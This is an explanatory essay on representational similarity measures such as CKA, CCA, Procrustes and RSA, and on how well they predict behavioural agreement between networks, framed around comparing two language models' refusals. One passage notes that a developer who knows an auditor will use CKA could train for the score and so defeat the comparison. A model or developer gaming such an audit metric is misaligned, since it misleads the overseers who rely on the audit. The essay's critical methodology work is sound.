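A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to a layer never changes the score. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues list six transformations that researchers commonly regard as leaving a representation essentially the same: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the layer, multiplying every activation by one constant, applying any invertible linear map, adding the same vector to every input's representation, and combining the previous two. Rotation and uniform rescaling are special cases of an invertible linear map, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

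Reordering, rotation, uniform rescaling and shifts do not affect any of the measures below if the analyst centers the layers and uses Euclidean distances. The measures respond differently to two other kinds of change.

| Measure | What it computes | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? | Unchanged if distances keep their order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Average correlation between the best-matched weighted sums of neurons | Yes | No |
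| Linear regression | Share of one layer's variance that a linear map from the other explains | Only for the layer used as predictor | No |
| Procrustes distance | Distance that remains after the best rotation, with both layers scaled to the same size | No | No |
| Linear CKA | Cosine between the centered similarity matrices | No | No |
| RSA with rank correlation | Rank correlation between two lists of distances | No | Yes |
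| Nearest-neighbor overlap | Share of each input's *k* nearest neighbors that both layers have in common | No | Yes |

Small choices can alter which transformations affect a similarity measure. Penalizing large regression weights makes the fit depend on how the predicting layer is stretched, and rotating or shifting a layer's activations changes the result of RSA based on one minus the correlation.

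Networks P and Q from the four-prompt example had a linear CKA of 0.94. Their average canonical correlation is 0.5, because the harm neurons correlate perfectly and the other two neurons don't correlate at all. Their nearest-neighbor overlap is 1 if we count one neighbor per prompt and 0.5 if we count two. We could not have predicted from any of these numbers that the networks' refusals agree only at chance level.

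### Why the right invariance depends on the readout

Some researchers want a measure to be invariant to every invertible linear map because the next layer could undo such a map. Whether it does depends on the readout. Suppose we multiply P's harm neuron by 0.1, so its values of 5 and 1 become 0.5 and 0.1. A new linear readout trained on the altered layer can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly, but P's own readout triggers a refusal only when the harm neuron exceeds 3, so P no longer refuses any prompts.

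CCA and regression both give the original and altered layers a score of 1, while linear CKA gives them 0.28. A score of 1 is better for a claim about what a new readout could do. CKA's lower score at least reflects a change that affects what P will do. But multiplying both neurons by 0.1 would disable P's readout just as completely, and every measure in the table would still give a perfect score.

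Kornblith and colleagues had a different objection to invariance under all linear maps. They showed that no measure with this property can give a meaningful similarity when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. This is the case for models A and B, so their average canonical correlation would be 1 for practically any pair of layers. To use CCA, the analyst would have to reduce the layers to far fewer dimensions or collect many more than 4,096 prompts.

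Measures that depend only on the order of distances miss changes that preserve that order. For example, nearest-neighbor overlap stays at 1 if a layer moves its harmful and harmless clusters further apart without reordering the distances. This is appropriate for a readout that classifies each prompt by its neighbors, but if the readout uses a fixed threshold, the move could carry a whole cluster across it and change how those prompts are classified.

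CKA does respond to such a stretch. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives an approximation for large sets of inputs when the differences between two layers are small:

$$1-\mathrm{CKA} \approx (1-\mathrm{CKA}_\phi) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\varsigma^2}$$

Here $\phi$ is a function that stretches the first layer's distances without reversing their order, and $\mathrm{CKA}_\phi$ is the score between those distances before and after stretching. The size of the remaining random disagreement is $\sigma$, and $\varsigma$ is the overall spread of the stretched distances. If CKA is 0.93 and there is no stretch, random disagreement about 37% as large as the spread would account for the 0.07 shortfall from 1. A stretch that leaves every prompt's neighbors the same could also account for all of it, and the score alone can't distinguish these cases.

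### How one prompt can dominate CKA

Linear CKA is also sensitive to inputs whose representations lie far from the rest. Suppose two layers are identical, and we move one input's representation a very long way in one of them. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that linear CKA then approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert x_1\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

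where $n$ is the number of inputs, $x_1$ is the original centered representation of the input we moved, and $d$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the layer effectively uses. For 512 prompts, a typical $x_1$ and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is 5/511, or about 0.01. The other 511 prompts still have exactly the same representations in both layers, apart from a common shift when we center them.

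The prompt can dominate the similarity matrix even at a finite distance. Suppose one unit is the typical distance of a representation from the layer's mean. With the same 512 prompts and participation ratio of 25, the centered similarity matrix has size (the square root of its summed squared entries) $a = 512/\sqrt{25} \approx 102$. A prompt $c$ units from the mean, in a direction that the other prompts don't use, adds a part of size about $c^2$. At $c=19$ this part is 361, over three times as large as everything the other prompts contribute.

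If the outlier appears in only one of two otherwise identical layers, and we ignore small cross terms, the score falls from 1 to

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+c^4}} \approx \frac{102}{375} \approx 0.27.$$

If the same prompt is an outlier in both layers, and the layers are otherwise unrelated, the score becomes

$$\frac{c^4}{a^2+c^4} \approx \frac{130{,}321}{140{,}807} \approx 0.93.$$

Without the outlier, the similarity score would be about 0.05. The 0.93 between Models A and B could therefore be due to a single strange prompt, such as one in an unusual format, and be almost no evidence about the other 511.

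Something similar happens in real networks. Nguyen and colleagues (2022, cited by Davari and colleagues) traced blocks of very high CKA between the later layers of large image classifiers to a few dominant images with shared characteristics. The easiest check is to leave out the prompts furthest from the mean and recompute the score. Kolling (2023) offers a more detailed check, a version of kernel alignment that gives each input its own similarity score, which shows whether the agreement or disagreement comes from all the inputs or only some.

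### Changing CKA while keeping the outputs

Moving a larger group of inputs lowers CKA, just as moving one does. Davari and colleagues generated 20,000 points in two separate clouds and moved one cloud away from the other. Distances within each cloud stayed the same and the clouds remained separate, but linear CKA between the original and altered points quickly fell below 0.2. They then took the last hidden layer of an image classifier and moved the representations of some images without crossing any class boundary. CKA fell almost to 0, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly in both versions.

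They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores. Starting from a classifier with 85.9% accuracy, they continued training it to keep its original outputs while making the table of CKA scores between its layers match a target.

| Target for the CKA between layers | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
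| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |
| Pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword | 85.3% to 85.7% |

Davari and colleagues did not specify how the networks should reach these targets. When they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made as similar as possible, training had moved part of one class far from the other images, much like the group they had moved by hand.

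High scores can also occur without manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, even though the filters looked very different and linear probes showed the layers were not equally useful.

Ordinary CKA scores can still be useful. Davari and colleagues say that the changes they made may never arise in many applications. They recommend the most caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloaded models. If B's developers knew that an auditor would use CKA to compare B with A, they could add the score to B's training objective.

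### Detecting the loss of useful information

A good measure should respond to changes that affect behavior and not to changes that don't. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, called these properties sensitivity and specificity and tested three measures for both. They took the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and computed its principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They deleted the components in order, starting with the least variation, and after each deletion trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of movie reviews.

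They counted the damage as detected once the measured difference was as large as the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85% of components, with accuracy at 70%. Projection-weighted CCA, a variant that gives more weight to directions that matter more to the layer's activations, reached it at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

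CKA is insensitive to small directions because the largest ones dominate it. Suppose two layers vary along the same directions, with standard deviations $s_i$ in one and $t_i$ in the other. After both layers are scaled to the same size, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of $(s_i-t_i)^2$, while CKA depends on products of $s_i^2$ and $t_i^2$, which give large directions much more weight. For example, if a layer has 10 directions with standard deviation 10 and 758 with standard deviation 1, deleting all 758 small directions gives a layer whose CKA with the original is 0.996. The corresponding Procrustes similarity, the cosine between the layers after the best rotation, is 0.75. If refusals depended on one of the small directions, deleting it would barely change CKA.

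However, sensitivity to small directions can make a measure respond more to the random seed than to depth. Under projection-weighted CCA, the seventh layer of one BERT model was further from the seventh layer of another model with a different seed than from any other layer of its own model. CKA separated the effect of depth from that of the random seed much better, and Procrustes was in between.

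Probe accuracy does not show what the network itself uses. In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) removed groups of neurons and measured how the network's own performance changed, as well as how much a linear decoder could still extract. Every similarity measure they tested tracked the change in decoding better than the change in the network's performance. Procrustes and CKA did better than CCA-based measures on average, but the difference was smaller for the network's performance. So even a well-chosen similarity score for A and B is better evidence about what readouts could find in the layers than about whether the models refuse.

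### Forecasting accuracy on unusual inputs

Ding and colleagues also tested whether similarity on ordinary inputs predicts differences in accuracy on unusual ones, a question close to the prediction about A and B. In each collection of models, they measured every model's distance from the most accurate one and correlated that distance with the gap in accuracy. They repeated this with probe accuracy, using layers of different depths and layers with deleted components. The table gives the Spearman correlations for language models.

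| What varied | Behavior | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed and layer depth | Probe accuracy on question answering (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Training seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on an antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
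| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

One hundred copies of the same pretrained BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds, performed about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on pairs with misleading word overlap ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Encouragingly, distances between the models' representations of ordinary sentences were moderately correlated with these differences in accuracy.

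When the pretraining seed varied too, the correlations nearly disappeared. They were also close to zero for 100 image classifiers trained from different seeds and tested on 19 kinds of corrupted image, averaging 0.06 for Procrustes and 0.04 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied less in these harder tests, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. If A and B come from separate pretraining runs, the harder tests resemble their case more closely, although the models tested were far smaller than current ones and the tests didn't measure refusals.

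### Forecasting agreement between models

Later studies compared individual outputs as well as accuracy. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) used 19 vision models, some with random weights, and 20 image datasets. For each model and dataset, they trained a linear readout on one layer's activations, usually the layer before the output. They then compared the readouts' answers on held-out images in several ways, including Cohen's kappa on which images each readout got right.

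This produced two tables for each dataset, one with the similarity of every pair of models' representations and one with the similarity of their behavior. The average correlation between the tables was highest for Procrustes.

| Measure | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The untrained models probably account for part of these correlations, because they behave very differently from trained ones and Procrustes, CKA and RSA were also the measures that best separated the two groups. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they examined mostly coarse differences and that other kinds of readout could change the ranking. It is hard to tell from their figures how well CKA would order competent, fully trained models. They also trained new readouts for every model, so their results are about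 functional similarity in what networks could output.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that covers 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests concern behavior, and these use ten trained models that differ only in their random seeds, with no untrained models for contrast. They check whether pairs with more similar last layers also have closer accuracies and closer outputs on each input.

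For BERT models that classified the sentiment of movie reviews, CKA had a rank correlation of −0.06 with similarity in accuracy and 0.48 with similarity in output probabilities. For an image classifier, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.30. A correlation of 0.48 is useful but far from decisive. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, then of any two pairs of models, the pair with the higher CKA has the more similar outputs about two times in three.

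No measure was consistently best. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a form of nearest-neighbor overlap, did best for images. Another test checked whether measures could distinguish models that had learned to rely on different shortcuts, which were artificial features that revealed the correct label. CKA separated the groups perfectly in one image classifier, with a score of 1.00, but scored only 0.38 in BERT, where the neighbor-based measures scored 0.64. An analyst worried that B refuses based on keywords might therefore choose a different measure from an analyst who wants to predict overall agreement.

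Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that are identical except that one first scales each layer to the same overall size. For one graph network, the scaled version's correlation with output similarity was 0.63, while the unscaled version's was −0.18.

CKA became popular in 2019, and its advantage over CCA has mostly held up since, although projection-weighted CCA did better in some of Ding and colleagues' tests. Other comparisons partly support their case for Procrustes, which consistently ranked in the top half of ReSi and came first in Bo and colleagues' comparison. For language models, however, the ReSi results favor CKA or distance correlation, a related measure that works with distances. The largest language model in ReSi has 1.7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to classify text, so these results are a reasonable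 starting point for A and B but don't test how chat models refuse.

These studies also don't show how to convert a similarity score into a rate of agreement. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with stitching results on image classifiers and notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. It also recomputes CKA on artificial images that one network represents the same way as the originals. On these images, CKA could differ greatly from the functional similarity that stitching indicated. An agreement of 0.93 on ordinary inputs may therefore depend on which inputs the analyst used.

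### Comparisons that begin with a fitted map

Many studies fit a linear map from one system to the other before scoring their similarity. In neuroscience, linear predictivity measures how accurately, after this map is fitted, a model's activations predict brain responses to new inputs. One example in The Transmitter's essay is Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for models of the brain, which uses regularized linear regression for the fit.

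Fitting a map between two systems makes sense when there is no reason to expect them to weight their features the same way, but it also lets very different systems score well. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones with high scores. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports successful stitching between networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data, and even from clusters of random noise into image classifiers. Presumably the map could send each cluster to a region that the readout assigns to a particular class, in which case the stitched network's accuracy would reflect the clusters and the map more than any shared representation of images.

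Testing fitted measures on new inputs removes one problem, overfitting, but some early criticism of these measures did not allow for this. Linear regression did badly in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, but they did not test the fitted maps on held-out data. Han and colleagues did in 2023, and found that regression could identify most but not all network architectures from noiseless activations.

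Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether held-out accuracy can also identify the right model when the data are as noisy as human behavior. They used THINGS, a public dataset in which people looked at three photographs of objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and chose the odd one out. They fit 20 vision models to 4.5 million of these judgments.

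For each model, they took the final layer's activations $X$, with one row per image, and learned a matrix $W$ that remixes the neurons. The similarity between images $a$ and $b$, written $S_{ab}$, is the inner product of their rows in $XW$. The model chooses $a$ as the odd one out with probability

$$\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}},$$

so it tends to pick the image that does not belong to the most similar pair. The temperature $T$ controls how random the choices are. If $a$ and $b$ have similarity 1 and the other two pairs have similarity 0, the model picks $c$ with probability 0.58 when $T$ is 1 and 0.79 when $T$ is 0.5.

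With real human judgments, the most flexible maps gave the best predictions. Several models came close to the limit set by disagreement among people, and none was significantly better than all the others. To test whether the model that predicts best would be the right one, Avitan and Golan ran a model recovery study, in which they generated the data themselves and so knew the right answer.

1. They adjusted each fitted model's temperature until its choices were as variable as people's. In the human data, one person's choice matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time.
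2. They chose one model as the true one and drew simulated human choices from its probabilities.
3. They fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch, including the one that had generated them.
4. They tested every model on new images and recorded whether the true one predicted best.
5. They repeated this with each model as the true one and 30 random samples of images, which made 600 simulations for each amount of data.

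Guessing would find the true model 5% of the time. The procedure found it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training judgments, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The success rate had leveled off by then, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights made no difference. When the researchers added ten more models, recovery with the largest dataset fell to about 70%. Even the true model's type of training (supervised, unsupervised or image–text), which was easier to identify, was identified correctly only 73.7% of the time. The errors were also systematic, in that one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, was often selected when another model had generated the data.

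### Why the wrong model can win

A flexible map makes models hard to tell apart because it can remove the differences between them. If one model's activations are an invertible linear transformation of another's, a full matrix can undo that transformation, so both models can make identical predictions for every image. No amount of data can then separate them unless the fitting procedure favors one model's matrix. Real models are not exact linear transformations of each other, but the closer they are, the smaller the differences left to detect.

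Avitan and Golan identified two properties that made models harder to recover from their own simulated choices. One was how much fitting changed a model's geometry, which they measured by comparing the distances between images before and after fitting. Models whose geometry had changed a lot were also worse at predicting choices that other models had generated. The fitting procedure penalizes matrices that differ from a simple rescaling of the original layer, so a large change may be hard to relearn from noisy choices. A model that starts closer to the target can then predict those choices better than the model that generated them.

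The other property was effective dimensionality, the number of directions along which a layer varies substantially. Models with more such directions after fitting were harder to recover, probably because noisy choices among three images provide less information about each direction when there are many to estimate. Both findings are correlational, since they come from a regression across 20 models.

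Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility in the map: no fitting, one weight per neuron, a map to ten dimensions, and a full matrix. Each increase in flexibility brought the models' predictions closer to the human judgments but made it harder to tell which model had generated simulated judgments. An analyst who chooses the level with the highest predictive accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that makes it hardest to identify the right model.

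The exact recovery rates depend on the 20 models and on the odd-one-out task. Brain recordings provide many continuous measurements per image instead of one choice, so the trade-off could be milder or more severe with brain data. Unlike the simulations, real studies also have the problem that the true model, the human brain, is never among the candidates.

### When prediction alone is enough

One can reply that a prediction doesn't need the right model to be useful. Avitan and Golan accept this for applications such as brain–computer interfaces, which need to decode brain activity accurately, whatever the underlying mechanism.

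The reply holds for claims about new inputs of the same kind. Suppose the analyst fits a map from A's activations to B's refusals on 400 of the prompts, and it correctly predicts B's refusals on the other 112. That is direct evidence that the map will work on more prompts from the same source, even if five other models would have predicted B equally well. The analyst only needs to check that the map predicts better than assuming that B refuses whatever A refuses.

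Predictive accuracy is not enough when the claim depends on why the predictions succeed. "B recognizes harm in the same way as A" is a claim about mechanism, and if very different models predict equally well, their accuracy can't settle it. Predictions about behavior under a distribution shift have the same problem. Avitan and Golan suggest testing on inputs outside the training distribution, or on inputs chosen because the candidate models disagree about them. For A and B, the analyst could fit one map that relies mostly on topic and another that relies mostly on wording, then collect B's replies to prompts on which the two maps make opposite predictions.

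### Choosing before seeing the scores

There are dozens of similarity measures, so an analyst who tries several and reports the highest score can make almost any two models look alike. The following procedure selects a measure before anyone computes a score for A and B.

1. **Describe the readout.** State whether the claim concerns a new readout or B's own. For a new linear readout, use regression tested on held-out prompts. For B's own readout, start with Procrustes or CKA, which respond when some directions shrink, and plan to examine the readout separately.
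2. **Fix the details.** Decide on the token position, centering, scaling, number of components or neighbors, and any regression penalty. State how to handle outlying prompts, for example by reporting the score with and without the five furthest from the mean.
3. **Test the measure on altered copies of A.** Rotate a layer and adjust the next weights to compensate, which leaves every reply the same. In another copy, fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The score should stay the same for the first copy and fall clearly for the second. If it stays high for both, the measure can't support a claim about refusals at that layer.
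4. **Test it on other pairs of models.** Collect pairs of similar size and training whose refusals are already known, and correlate each candidate measure with kappa. Leave out untrained or obviously broken models, which would make any measure look better. Keep the measure that orders these pairs best, and drop similarity scores altogether if none beats a simple predictor such as the difference in refusal rates.
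5. **Run a recovery test if the comparison involves fitting.** Simulate refusals from each candidate model in turn and count how often the procedure picks the right one. If it often fails, reduce the flexibility of the map or limit the claim to prediction on similar prompts.
6. **Name a second measure with different invariances.** Nearest-neighbor overlap is a good companion to CKA because a few distant prompts can't dominate it. Write down in advance how to interpret a disagreement. A high CKA with low overlap, for instance, would suggest that the models share a broad division of the prompts but arrange the prompts within each group differently.

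## Finding out which features of the inputs drive the score

Even a well-chosen measure compares two systems only on the inputs the analyst used. If two features vary together across those inputs, a network that uses one can look very similar to a network that uses the other. A feature can also control what a network does but account for so little of a layer's activity that it hardly affects the score.

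### How different features can produce the same distances

Suppose network S represents only shape, with one neuron that measures how elongated an object is on a scale from 0 to 10. Network T represents only texture, with one neuron for roughness. We show both networks four photographs.

| Object | Elongation (network S) | Roughness (network T) |
|---|---|---|
| Marble | 1 | 1 |
| Apple | 2 | 2 |
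| Corn cob | 8 | 8 |
| Rope | 9 | 9 |

The two RDMs are identical. For example, the marble and the apple are 1 apart in both networks, and the marble and the corn cob are 7 apart in both. RSA and linear CKA both give a perfect score, although S ignores texture and T ignores shape.

Replacing the apple with a coconut (elongation 2, roughness 8) and the corn cob with a candle (elongation 8, roughness 2) lowers the Pearson correlation between the RDMs from 1 to −0.44. The marble and the coconut, for example, are 1 apart in S but 7 apart in T. The networks also behave less alike. If S classifies an object as "long" when its neuron exceeds 5, and T classifies an object as "rough" by the same rule, their decisions match on all four of the original objects but on only two of the four in the new set.

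*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of overlap a second-order confound. With an ordinary confound, a network can get the right answer from the wrong feature. In the second set of photographs, for example, every object still has its own roughness value, so a network could identify all four from texture alone. A second-order confound also requires the distances between the objects in one feature to correlate with their distances in the other.

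In the mimic effect, systems that use different features end up with similar geometries. In the modulation effect, the score for the same two systems rises or falls with the choice of inputs. The simplest demonstration uses two functions, one that depends on the straight-line distance between points and one that depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. Clusters of points around (1, 8) and (8, 1) are far apart and lie in different directions from the origin, so the two functions give highly correlated similarity matrices. Clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also far apart but lie in the same direction, so the correlation is low.

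### Networks that classify images by a single pixel

To test whether this could happen in realistic systems, Dujmović and colleagues added confounds to photographs. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and measured the distances between categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added one pixel to every image, in a position that revealed the category, and trained new networks on the altered images. For some networks, they used a search algorithm to choose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the ordinary classifier's distances between categories. For others, the two sets of distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

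The new networks classified almost perfectly when the pixel was present and at about chance when it was absent, so they relied on it entirely. Even so, on images with the pixel, RSA scores between the networks with matching positions and the ordinary classifier were about as high as scores between two ordinary classifiers. The other arrangements scored much lower, and every arrangement scored low on images without the pixel.

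Two further experiments compared such networks with inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing in primates. The test statistics come from the study's supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*.

| Compared with | Images | How the researchers placed the cue | RSA score with the cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
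| Macaque IT | 3,200, in 8 categories | To match distances between categories in the macaque data | Not significantly different from an ordinary network's (p = 0.384) |
| Human IT | 92, in 6 categories | By hand, following the hierarchy of categories | Not significantly different from an ordinary network's (p = 0.647) |

The human experiment is the more worrying of the two because the researchers placed the pixels without using the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and away from those for inanimate ones, and put the pixels for faces closer together than those for bodies. Random positions gave a significantly lower score. Natural features could follow the same hierarchy, since photographs of dogs and cats probably resemble each other in color, texture and background more than either resembles photographs of ships.

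A non-significant difference does not show that two scores are equal, especially with only a few dozen networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers also computed RSA on the five images per category whose activations were closest to the category's average, which probably made agreement about categories count for more. The experiments show only that confounds can produce a brain-like score. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether confounds explain published matches between networks and brains, although *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* (2024), a later workshop paper, argues that the datasets in use probably contain confounds.

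### What defenders of RSA can answer

One defense of RSA is that it ignores some details on purpose. Dujmović and colleagues report that Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, and also Kriegeskorte and Wei, have pointed out that two systems can have the same geometry but different patterns of activity across their neurons. A later stage that depends only on the geometry can ignore how the information is distributed across the neurons. This answers the objection that RSA overlooks differences between individual neurons, but it does not address the difference between S and T, which respond to different features of the photographs.

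A more radical defense is that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. If so, two systems with the same geometry represent the world in the same way by definition. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued against a version of this view in the 1990s. One person might represent a dog as low in size and medium in speed, and another might represent it as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has similar coordinates in both minds, but the two people think different things about it. Even if the view is right about meaning, it doesn't make behavioral predictions more reliable. S and T would count as having the same representations for the first four objects and different ones for the second four. An analyst who had seen only the first four would still have wrongly predicted that S and T would agree about coconuts.

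The most practical answer is to use RSA to compare explicit hypotheses. Dujmović and colleagues endorse this approach, which they credit to Naselaris and Kay. The analyst builds one RDM from the objects' shapes and another from their textures, then checks which better matches the system's RDM. This can answer the objection about confounds if the analyst has thought of the right features and the inputs give those features different RDMs. The marble, apple, corn cob and rope don't meet the second condition, because the shape and texture hypotheses predict the same distances between them.

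*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Conventional scores may be enough to identify models that predict neural activity, but claims that a model and a brain use similar algorithms may need stronger evidence.

Recording and preprocessing brain activity can also change the distances that RSA compares, as Ramirez (2026) argues in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*. Different plausible assumptions about noise can even reverse a conclusion. Artificial networks mostly avoid this problem because researchers can read their activations exactly, but they are just as vulnerable to confounded inputs.

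### Features that matter but barely register

Confounds make scores too high for the conclusion drawn from them. Similarity measures can also miss features that a network depends on. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly on strings they had not seen in training.

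The researchers then predicted each neuron's activation in the last hidden layer from one feature's value at a time and calculated the share of the layer's total variance that these predictions explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The network nevertheless used both. Pushing the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the easy one, and this took a smaller push than reversing the answer about the easy feature.

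This imbalance has a large effect on similarity scores. Suppose that in each of two layers the easy feature carries 50% of the variance, the hard feature carries 5%, and 45 other directions, unrelated between the layers, carry 1% each. Linear CKA works with squared variances, so the easy feature counts 100 times as much as the hard one. If the layers have only the easy feature in common, and we ignore chance correlations, the score is

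$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2+0.05^2+45\times 0.01^2} \approx 0.97.$$

If they share the hard feature as well, the score rises only to 0.98.

Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. Networks that had learned both tasks looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look very similar even to each other. In experiments with several hard tasks, networks trained on those tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

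### Why easy features take up more of a layer

One cause is the order of learning. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to keep a larger share of the layer. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close.

The other cause is that networks can compute a hard feature in several non-equivalent ways. For example, one network might compute the XOR of two inputs using one neuron for "at least one is true" and another for "not both are true", and output true when both neurons are active. A second network might use one neuron for "only the first is true" and another for "only the second is true", and output true when either is active.

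| Inputs | First network's neurons | Second network's neurons | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | No |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | No |

The first network gives the two "yes" inputs the same representation and keeps the two "no" inputs apart. The second does the reverse. The Pearson correlation between the two networks' squared distances is exactly −1, although the networks give the same answer to every input. Neither layer can be recovered from the other, because each discards a distinction that the other keeps.

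In a larger network, a mixture of such codes spreads a hard feature's variance over many directions, and a single feature label captures only part of it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the digits that determine the hard feature, which covers any way of encoding it. A large gap remained with this change alone, but it disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first. Encoding and training order together therefore seem to account for most of the effect.

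They found related biases in transformers and image classifiers, though the direction sometimes changed. In one experiment, convolutional networks favored color, the easiest feature, while ResNets, which add connections that skip layers, favored shape. Some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, slightly favored the hard feature. In transformers that answered questions about sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, took up more of the layer before the output than features with two values, such as singular or plural. Refusal has only two values, so it could plausibly take up little of a layer, although language models learn it under very different conditions from those in these experiments.

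Homomorphic encryption, a method for computing with data while they remain encrypted, is the extreme case. A simplified version handles only addition. To encrypt 12 and 30, we add a different secret number to each, say 71 and 45, and keep only the last two digits, which gives 83 and 75. Someone who knows neither secret can add these and again keep two digits to get 58. The owner of the secrets subtracts their sum, 116, to get −58, then adds 100 to get the right answer, 42. If we encrypt 12 again with a new secret number, the result has no predictable relation to 83, so distances between encrypted values carry no information about the original numbers. Full schemes also allow multiplication, and therefore almost any calculation.

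A system that worked this way could compute the same function as an ordinary network and still have an RSA score near zero with it. Lampinen and colleagues use the example to show that a system need not store information in a form that simple methods can read. They also note that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, so real networks may face pressure toward simpler formats. They don't conclude that similarity scores are useless. The easy feature did affect the networks' outputs, and the networks trained on both tasks resembled the easy-only networks because they shared part of the computation.

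### Small differences that show up on new inputs

A feature with little variance may have no visible effect on a network's output for familiar inputs and still determine its output for unfamiliar ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers trained on sequences of nested brackets. To predict the right closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers took the vectors that determine which earlier bracket the model attends to, kept only the few dimensions along which these vectors varied most, and ran the model with the compressed vectors.

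With only four dimensions, the compressed model almost always made the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the compressed model often disagreed with it. A version with eight dimensions also failed on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, at depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The leading dimensions seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but miss finer distinctions that the model needed in new cases.

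A simplified model can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues instead made the model attend to a single bracket at a time, the simplified model matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. For larger models trained on Java code, the compressed and original versions agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference. Compressing one component, which helps to copy words from earlier in the code, caused the largest drop. It reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other languages.

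Friedman and colleagues did not compute similarity scores between separate networks, but the dimensions they kept are the kind that dominate CKA, so two networks could easily have a high CKA despite differences like these.

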